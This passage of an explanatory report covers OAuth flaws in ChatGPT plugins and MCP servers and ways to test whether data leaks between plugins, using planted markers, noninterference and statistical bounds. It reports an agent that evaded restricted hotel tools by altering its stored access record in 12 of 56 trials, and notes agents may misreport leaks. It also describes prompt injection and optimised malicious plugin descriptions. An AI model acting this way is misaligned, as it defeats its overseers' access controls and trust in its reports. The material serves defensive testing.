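| Nested context pollution | Let an attacker change a return address stored inside the login data | 7 (5.9%) |
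| Code replay | Accepted a one-time code more than once | 6 (5.0%) |
| Weak state | Didn't use an unpredictable value to connect the reply to the login | 3 (2.5%) |

Combining malicious registration with blind client trust gives 115 servers with a client registration flaw, which is the study's headline figure of 96.6%.

In a malicious registration attack on the calendar plugin, the attacker would register a client called "Calendar Assistant" with a return address on their own website, then send the user a link to the calendar company's real sign-in page. If the user signed in and approved the request, the authorisation server would send the code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and read the user's meetings. PKCE wouldn't help, because the attacker started the login and has the verifier. The user's best chance to notice the attack is on the consent page, but 72 of the servers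 didn't show where the code would go.

Servers that log in to another service for the user can fail in a less obvious way. Zhou and colleagues describe a server for managing database projects that stored the client's return address in `state`, a piece of login data that travelled through the user's browser and back. The server didn't check whether anyone had altered it, so an attacker could replace the address and send a victim the modified link. After the victim signed in, the server would forward the login code to the attacker. The researchers recommend keeping the return address on the server and sending only a meaningless reference through the browser.

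In another case, a document-editing server accepted an attacker's return address and allowed logins without PKCE. According to the researchers, a stolen code was enough to take over the account because PKCE was missing. But an attacker who writes the link could put their own challenge in it and redeem the code with the matching verifier. Strictly checking return addresses would therefore be the more important fix for this attack. Enforcing PKCE is still worthwhile because it protects logins that the user's own client started.

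### How representative are the 119 servers?

The sample is narrow. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, since they couldn't automate tests of the others. They then removed servers for these reasons:

| Reason for removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicates, such as several copies of one service | 387 |
| Company access controls | 316 |
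| Connection or execution failures | 207 |
| Registration address didn't work | 50 |
| No authentication required | 32 |
| Login finished without any action by the user | 7 |
| Left to test | 119 |

The 96.6% figure therefore applies to servers that offer dynamic registration. A server that accepts only clients its developer has approved can't have the malicious registration flaw, so the rate for all OAuth servers could be much lower. Leaving out the 316 servers with company access controls probably also removed some of the better protected ones.

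Dynamic registration also largely explains why every server had a flaw, because 114 of the 119 had the malicious registration flaw. Some security engineers might call open registration a risky feature rather than a flaw, as long as the consent page makes the destination clear. The PKCE and consent page results are harder to dismiss, because each is a specific protection that most of the servers lacked.

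The study doesn't show how many accounts attackers have taken over. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before accessing anyone's data, and most of the attacks require a victim to open a link and sign in. But nine of the flaws were serious enough to receive CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, and seven of those were for malicious registration. Dynamic registration was deprecated two months later, which should help new servers, though existing ones may keep it for years.

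### When the login belongs to someone else

The platform's handling of a login can also be flawed. In March 2024 Salt Labs, the research team of Salt Security, reported a flaw in how ChatGPT installed plugins. An attacker could begin installing a plugin, obtain a login code for their own account and send a victim a link containing that code. If the victim opened the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin for them with the attacker's credentials, without checking that the victim had started the installation.

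In this attack, the victim unknowingly uses the attacker's token, rather than the attacker stealing the victim's. With the calendar plugin, a meeting that the victim asked ChatGPT to add would appear in the attacker's calendar. The back end would receive a valid token from the real ChatGPT and couldn't easily detect that the wrong person was using it. ChatGPT could prevent this by creating an unpredictable `state` value at the start of each login and accepting only a reply that contains it.

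Salt Labs also found a flaw in PluginLab, a toolkit that developers used to build plugins. PluginLab issued a login code for any user whose identifier the caller supplied, without checking that the caller was that user. One affected plugin, AskTheCode, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, so an attacker could have reached a victim's private code.

### The right user but the wrong data

A back end can identify the user correctly and still return someone else's data. In June 2025, the project management software company Asana disclosed that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed one customer's information to users at other companies. Asana took the server offline to fix the bug. Those users had legitimate access to the server, so stronger identification of callers would not have prevented the problem.

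A server can cause such a leak by reusing a login. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly store the result of one authorisation and use it for later tool calls, whoever makes them. If the calendar server reused one user's token for the service behind it when handling the next caller's request, that caller would see the first user's meetings. The server needs to store each token under its user's identity and look up the caller's token for every request.

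### What the back end has to enforce itself

Suppose the calendar company does everything possible to ensure that requests come only from ChatGPT. It requires mutual TLS and rejects all other clients. The back end must still make its own decision about each request, because ChatGPT's certificate is the same for every user and the model chooses the inputs. A simplified version of the code for deleting a meeting might be:

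```python
def delete_event(token, event_id):
    user = check_token(token, issuer=CALENDAR_LOGIN,
                       audience=CALENDAR_SERVER)
    require("events:delete" in user.scopes)
    event = events.find(event_id)
    require(event.owner == user.id)
    events.delete(event_id)
```

The code takes the user's identity from the token, not from the tool call. If the tool had an input called `user_email`, the model might fill it in wrongly, or an attacker could use prompt injection to change it. The `event_id` comes from the model, so the code compares the meeting's owner with the user in the token. Without that comparison, anyone with a valid login could try other IDs and delete other people's meetings. A real calendar would need a more complicated rule, since people share calendars and some people manage their employers' calendars.

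OpenAI tells developers to enforce scopes on every tool call and to validate all inputs on the server, even when the model supplied them. For the calendar, this means rejecting impossible dates and limiting how many events one request can return.

These checks can't detect a confused deputy, because the token is valid and the user owns the meeting. OpenAI advises requiring human confirmation for irreversible operations. A separate approval on the calendar company's own website, like Zapier's, would give the back end its own evidence that the user agreed.

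Asking for approval every time would be annoying, so the calendar company could make deletion reversible, for example by keeping deleted meetings for 30 days. It could then require separate approval only for actions it can't undo, such as emailing an invitation to someone outside the company. The back end should also keep its own audit log, recording the user, the client and the action for each request.

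## How can anyone test whether isolation holds?

ChatGPT's means of detecting and enforcing plugin isolation seemed insufficient in practice to Ren, based on an early finding that clients could reach plugins without going through the platform. The thesis then tested those direct calls. It did not test whether data leaked from one plugin to another inside ChatGPT, which requires a different kind of experiment.

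A tester can check a direct call fairly easily by seeing whether the back end returns data to an outside program or rejects the request. Leaks between plugins are harder to judge because the travel company is supposed to receive something that depends on the calendar. For example, a tester who finds "Tuesday after 15:00" in a flight search has to decide whether that counts as a leak.

### Changing only the private data

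In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property called noninterference, which a system has if changing the secret information never changes what an outsider observes. To test for it here, someone would change the calendar, repeat the same request and compare what the travel company received each time.

Strict noninterference would make the assistant useless for this task, since moving a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday ought to change the flight search. *Violet* (2026), which covers formal proofs about programs, includes a version that allows "declassification", meaning that a program may reveal certain information. It compares only runs that reveal the same permitted information. If the travel company may learn when the user is busy, the rule becomes:

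if busy times in calendar 1 = busy times in calendar 2, then the travel company receives the same thing from both

The tester could swap Tuesday's meeting with the lawyer for a dentist's appointment of the same length at the same time. If isolation holds, the flight search shouldn't change.

In practice its wording will change anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a standard definition of noninterference for such systems, which compares the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. The tester therefore has to repeat the test many times with each calendar. A log of one real conversation can't establish noninterference, however harmless it looks, because noninterference is defined by comparing runs.

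*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) changes the attacker's text instead of the secret. In the Lisbon example, that would mean running the same request with an honest travel description and with a malicious one, then subtracting the honest description's leak rate from the malicious one's. The difference is how much the attacker raised the leak rate above what it would have been anyway.

### A test with planted markers

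A tester can do all of this with accounts and a server of their own, so nobody else's data is at risk:

1. Create a calendar with invented meetings. Put a different marker, such as "Harrow Quill 7291", in each title, note and guest list, including those of some meetings outside next week.
2. Build a travel plugin with a flight search and a free-text "notes" field, and log everything its server receives.
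3. Start a new conversation with memory off, and ask for a flight to Lisbon that fits around next week's meetings.
4. Search the travel server's log for the markers.
5. Repeat the request many times, then do the same with a second calendar that has the same meeting times but different text.
6. In a few separate runs, tell the assistant to pass on a meeting's title. If that marker doesn't turn up in the log, the test would miss real leaks too.

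A different marker in each field shows which field a leak came from. If the calendar server's log shows that the model fetched marked meetings outside next week, the model collected more than the task required, even if it never sent them to the travel company. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests for this across 1,182 cases by recording the name, inputs and result of each tool call.

Planted secrets are an old way to detect intruders, and *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) cites work on them from 2003. With language models, the form of the marker matters. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that the default marker checks in two detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, didn't work because the model left the marker out of its answers. The model seemed to treat the symbols around the marker as comment syntax. An unusual name in a meeting title is less likely to be left out for this reason.

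Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment, reported in *MCPHunt*. They planted realistic but fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, and gave five models 147 tasks with eight MCP servers. There was no attacker. Software searched the models' later tool calls for the planted strings.

The researchers separated tasks whose instructions required copying everything from tasks that asked only for something like a summary or a script. GPT-5.4 carried secrets across a boundary in 81.0% of runs on the copying tasks and 13.5% of runs on the others. The combined rate of 25.6% would have been misleading, because a model that copies a password after the user says "copy everything" is following instructions. Across the five models, the rate on tasks that didn't require copying everything ranged from 11.5% to 41.3%.

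Deciding what a task requires still takes judgement. Two outsiders independently sorted the 147 MCPHunt tasks and agreed on 138. In the Lisbon example, the location of Tuesday's last meeting could affect how soon the user can reach the airport, but people might disagree about whether the travel company needs to know it.

### What zero leaks in 300 runs would mean

Suppose the tester finds no markers in 300 runs. If the true leak rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

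(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common it could still be. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the upper bound as roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. By the same rule, 30 test runs without a leak give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. A bound of 1% is less reassuring on a large platform, because a 1% leak rate would mean 10,000 leaks a day if users made a million such requests daily.

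The calculation assumes that the tester would notice every leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see zero events to ask how thorough the detection was. If the marker search catches only a share s of leaks, the bound becomes:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of runs × s)

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested how often markers on web pages survived processing before reaching a model. When a language model extracted the text, every visible marker in the paper's reported results survived more than 60% of the time. If the calendar test caught 60% of leaks, the bound on the leak rate after 300 clean runs would rise from 1% to about 1.7%.

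The bound also applies only to the kind of run tested. In MCPHunt, GPT-5.4's rate varied from 0% when secrets were merely nearby to 74.4% when data came from a web page in a browser. Three hundred clean runs with a calendar are therefore weak evidence about a browser plugin. The tester would also have to repeat the test after a model update.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the statistics because they don't choose plugin descriptions at random. They can try thousands, keep the best one and use it on every user. *ContextLeak* trained its attack on about 150,000 descriptions. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) states the limitation: "passing n trials bounds a rate and not a possibility." A stronger test would let a skilled attacker revise the description after each attempt, then measure the best version on fresh runs. A better attacker might still find a more effective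 description.

A tester can sometimes rule out a leak by examining the interface. Baig and colleagues studied tools for reading hotel data, where one login could cover several hotels. When a tool had an input for the hotel, the server answered all 26 attempts to read data from a hotel outside the user's task. The researchers then removed that input, so no tool call could name another hotel. Similarly, a flight search that accepts only airport codes and dates has no field for a lawyer's name.

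An argument that isolation holds still needs testing. In 12 of 56 trials, an agent got around restricted hotel tools by altering the stored record of which hotels it could access. Testers should check for leaks in the tool server's log, because an agent may not report them accurately.

### Leaks that contain no marker

Searching for a marker would miss a leak if the model revealed the appointment without copying its title. For example, the model might ask the flight search tool for "a flexible ticket because of a legal matter". A marker search would also miss a related risk that *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines, in which an assistant combines several tools' results to reach a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't require.

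In MCPHunt, a language model reviewed 150 runs in which the string search had found nothing, and it flagged 8.0% of them as disclosing sensitive information. This suggests that exact matching undercounts leaks, but the 8.0% isn't a measured miss rate because the model's judgements could be wrong.

Alpay and Alpay define leakage partly as an observer's ability to guess which secret led to an output. After 150 runs with the lawyer calendar and 150 with the dentist calendar, the tester could remove the markers, shuffle the flight searches and ask someone to guess which calendar each one came from. A guesser with no useful information would get about 150 right, and would score between 133 and 167 in 95% of such tests. If the guesser got 180 right, the searches would almost certainly be revealing something about the appointment. A score near 150 would be weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because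 a better guesser might notice more.

### What each method can see

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record what a test plugin receives | The exact data that the platform sent to that plugin | What other plugins received |
| Read manifests and code | What a plugin asks for, and some unsafe handling of data | What the model will send, and how the live server is set up |
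| Probe live servers with permission | Whether a back end refuses bad tokens and requests for other users' data | Leaks inside the assistant |
| Monitor real use | What happened in recorded conversations | Attacks that nobody has tried yet, and calls that bypass the monitor |

Yan and colleagues used the first method when they logged the requests that reached their own small plugin. They could have tested for leaks with the same setup by adding a second plugin and some markers.

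Reading code works on a much larger scale. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) applied automatic code analysis to 10,655 MCP servers and found exposed tokens and passwords. But even if a flight search tool has no faulty code, the model could still mention the lawyer in an ordinary "notes" field. *PACE* (2026) points out that a tool's effect depends on everything else in the model's context, so reviewing the tool's text can't cover every case.

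*AgentRaft* (2026) tries to close part of this gap. It maps which tools could pass data to each other and has several language models vote on whether a transfer went beyond what the task needed. This could cover many more cases than human reviewers can, though the models might all miss the same violations.

The text can also change after a review. Padilla's testing software reads a server's list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and reads the list again to look for unannounced changes. This would catch a server that changes its tools quickly, but not one that waits a week.

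Padilla probed other people's servers, so the tests left out overload attacks and often relied on indirect signs. One server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of 0.3, which suggested that it had tried to reach an internal cloud address. The software gave each finding a confidence score out of 100, and Padilla manually checked findings that scored 70 or more. A tester with the calendar company's permission could get clearer answers by creating two accounts and using one account's token to request the other's meetings.

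Refused requests can be hard to interpret too. Ren acknowledged not knowing whether some errors came from the plugin's restrictions or from the test's own requests. Testing one request at a time can also miss weaknesses that appear only after several steps.

### How much does monitoring catch?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that researchers have focused on testing and filters and neglected monitoring after release. They propose recording details at each stage of a request, such as where retrieved documents came from and whether a tool's output contains instructions. This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how many leaks such monitoring would catch.

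Published error rates for commercial monitoring tools seem to be scarce. OpenAI describes automatic monitoring of plugin activity but doesn't state how often the monitoring misses a leak or flags a harmless call. Without both numbers, a customer can't tell whether a month without alerts means nothing leaked.

The best available figure comes from a small trial in MCPHunt, which added a guard that tracked the planted secrets and blocked tool calls that would have written them elsewhere. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of unsafe runs fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the model completed about as many tasks as before. The trial covered 39 pairs of runs and only browser data, which was the worst case in the main experiment. A commercial monitor has a harder task because it must also work out which text is private.

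### What OpenAI's logs record

The plugin log that companies can export from ChatGPT has separate records for requests and responses. This is a shortened version of OpenAI's sample request:

```json
{
  "type": "APP_LOG",
  "timestamp": "2025-11-15T20:12:24.551203Z",
  "actor": { "user_email": "user@example.org" },
  "app_name": "gdrive",
  "conversation_id": "c-7cda9b2e",
  "log_type": "request",
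  "input": { "query": "List recent architecture decisions" }
}
```

These records make the marker test easier for a company. It could plant markers in a test employee's calendar and search the requests to every other plugin, including plugins whose servers it doesn't control. In the Lisbon example, the `input` field would show whether ChatGPT had mentioned the lawyer to the real travel company.

OpenAI keeps the log files for only 30 days and doesn't provide records from before a company started using the system. It advises companies that need the files for longer to download them continuously. If a company discovers in December that a plugin was collecting too much data in September, it can investigate only if it saved the September files.

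The response records may not include everything the model read. OpenAI describes their contents as "normalized", and its sample response has only the titles and addresses of two documents. An investigator looking for a hidden instruction might need the full text.

OpenAI also suggests having employees with different access rights enter the same prompts and compare the answers before a wide rollout. This is a good way to check whether one employee can see another's files. It doesn't check whether one plugin receives another's data, but a company could add markers to the same trial to test for that.

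### Finding a direct call by comparing logs

A direct call to the calendar leaves no record at OpenAI, so an investigator has to look for requests that appear in the calendar server's log and nowhere in ChatGPT's. OpenAI's documented fields don't include a request number that the back end is known to receive as well. The investigator can instead match records by user, operation and inputs, allow a difference of a few seconds, and use each ChatGPT record only once. An invented example:

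| Time at the calendar server | User | Request | Matching ChatGPT record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | Ana | List events, 7–11 December | 09:14:02 |
| 11:30:46 | Ben | List events, 8 December | 11:30:45 |
| 11:52:10 | Ana | List events, all of 2026 | None |
| 16:20:31 | Ben | Delete event 5107 | None |

The last two requests didn't come through the company's ChatGPT workspace, unless a record is missing. Ben may have deleted a meeting in the calendar's phone app. Ana's request for a whole year of events looks more suspicious, but she could have connected another assistant. The server can help distinguish these cases if it also records which client each token was issued to. A stolen ChatGPT token would still be listed as ChatGPT's, so requests with a ChatGPT token but no matching record deserve attention first.

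Some mismatches have ordinary causes. OpenAI aims to have 99% of records in a log file within 30 minutes, so the investigator should wait before treating a record as missing. The two servers' clocks may not match, and ChatGPT may resend a request if the first attempt fails.

The main obstacle is that the two logs often belong to different companies. Ana's employer can export ChatGPT's records, but the calendar company holds the server's logs. A business that runs its own MCP server has both sets, though an ordinary ChatGPT user may not have either one.

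### Who can run these tests?

Anyone who can add a custom plugin to their own account can run the marker test. The result might not hold for plugins in the public directory, since OpenAI may apply different checks to them. Researchers often avoid commercial assistants. Alpay and Alpay tested two small Qwen models, and Li and colleagues ran the MCPHunt models in their own test system. These experiments are easier to repeat, but they leave out the protections that ChatGPT or Claude might add.

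Only the platform can see what was in the model's context when it wrote a tool call. This matters because a test without leaks has two possible explanations. The private text may never have reached the model that wrote the flight search, or it may have been there and the model left it out. Alpay and Alpay separate the two:

leak rate = q × (leak rate when the text is visible) + (1 − q) × (leak rate when it isn't)

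Here q is the share of runs in which the private text is visible to the model. Suppose the model never leaks the text when it isn't visible. An overall leak rate of 1% could then mean that the appointment is always visible (q = 1) and the model leaks it 1% of the time, or that it is visible in 10% of runs (q = 0.1) and the model leaks it in 10% of those. Better separation would help in both cases, but an outsider who knows only the overall rate can't tell how much separation already exists.

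An independent auditor with access to the platform could measure both parts. OpenAI says that its platform has SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification and that outside auditors examine its wider security programme. Both standards concern how a company manages security, and OpenAI doesn't mention an audit that tested whether data moves between plugins. It offers further documents through its Trust Portal, so such an audit could exist. It is also unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Microsoft has published one.
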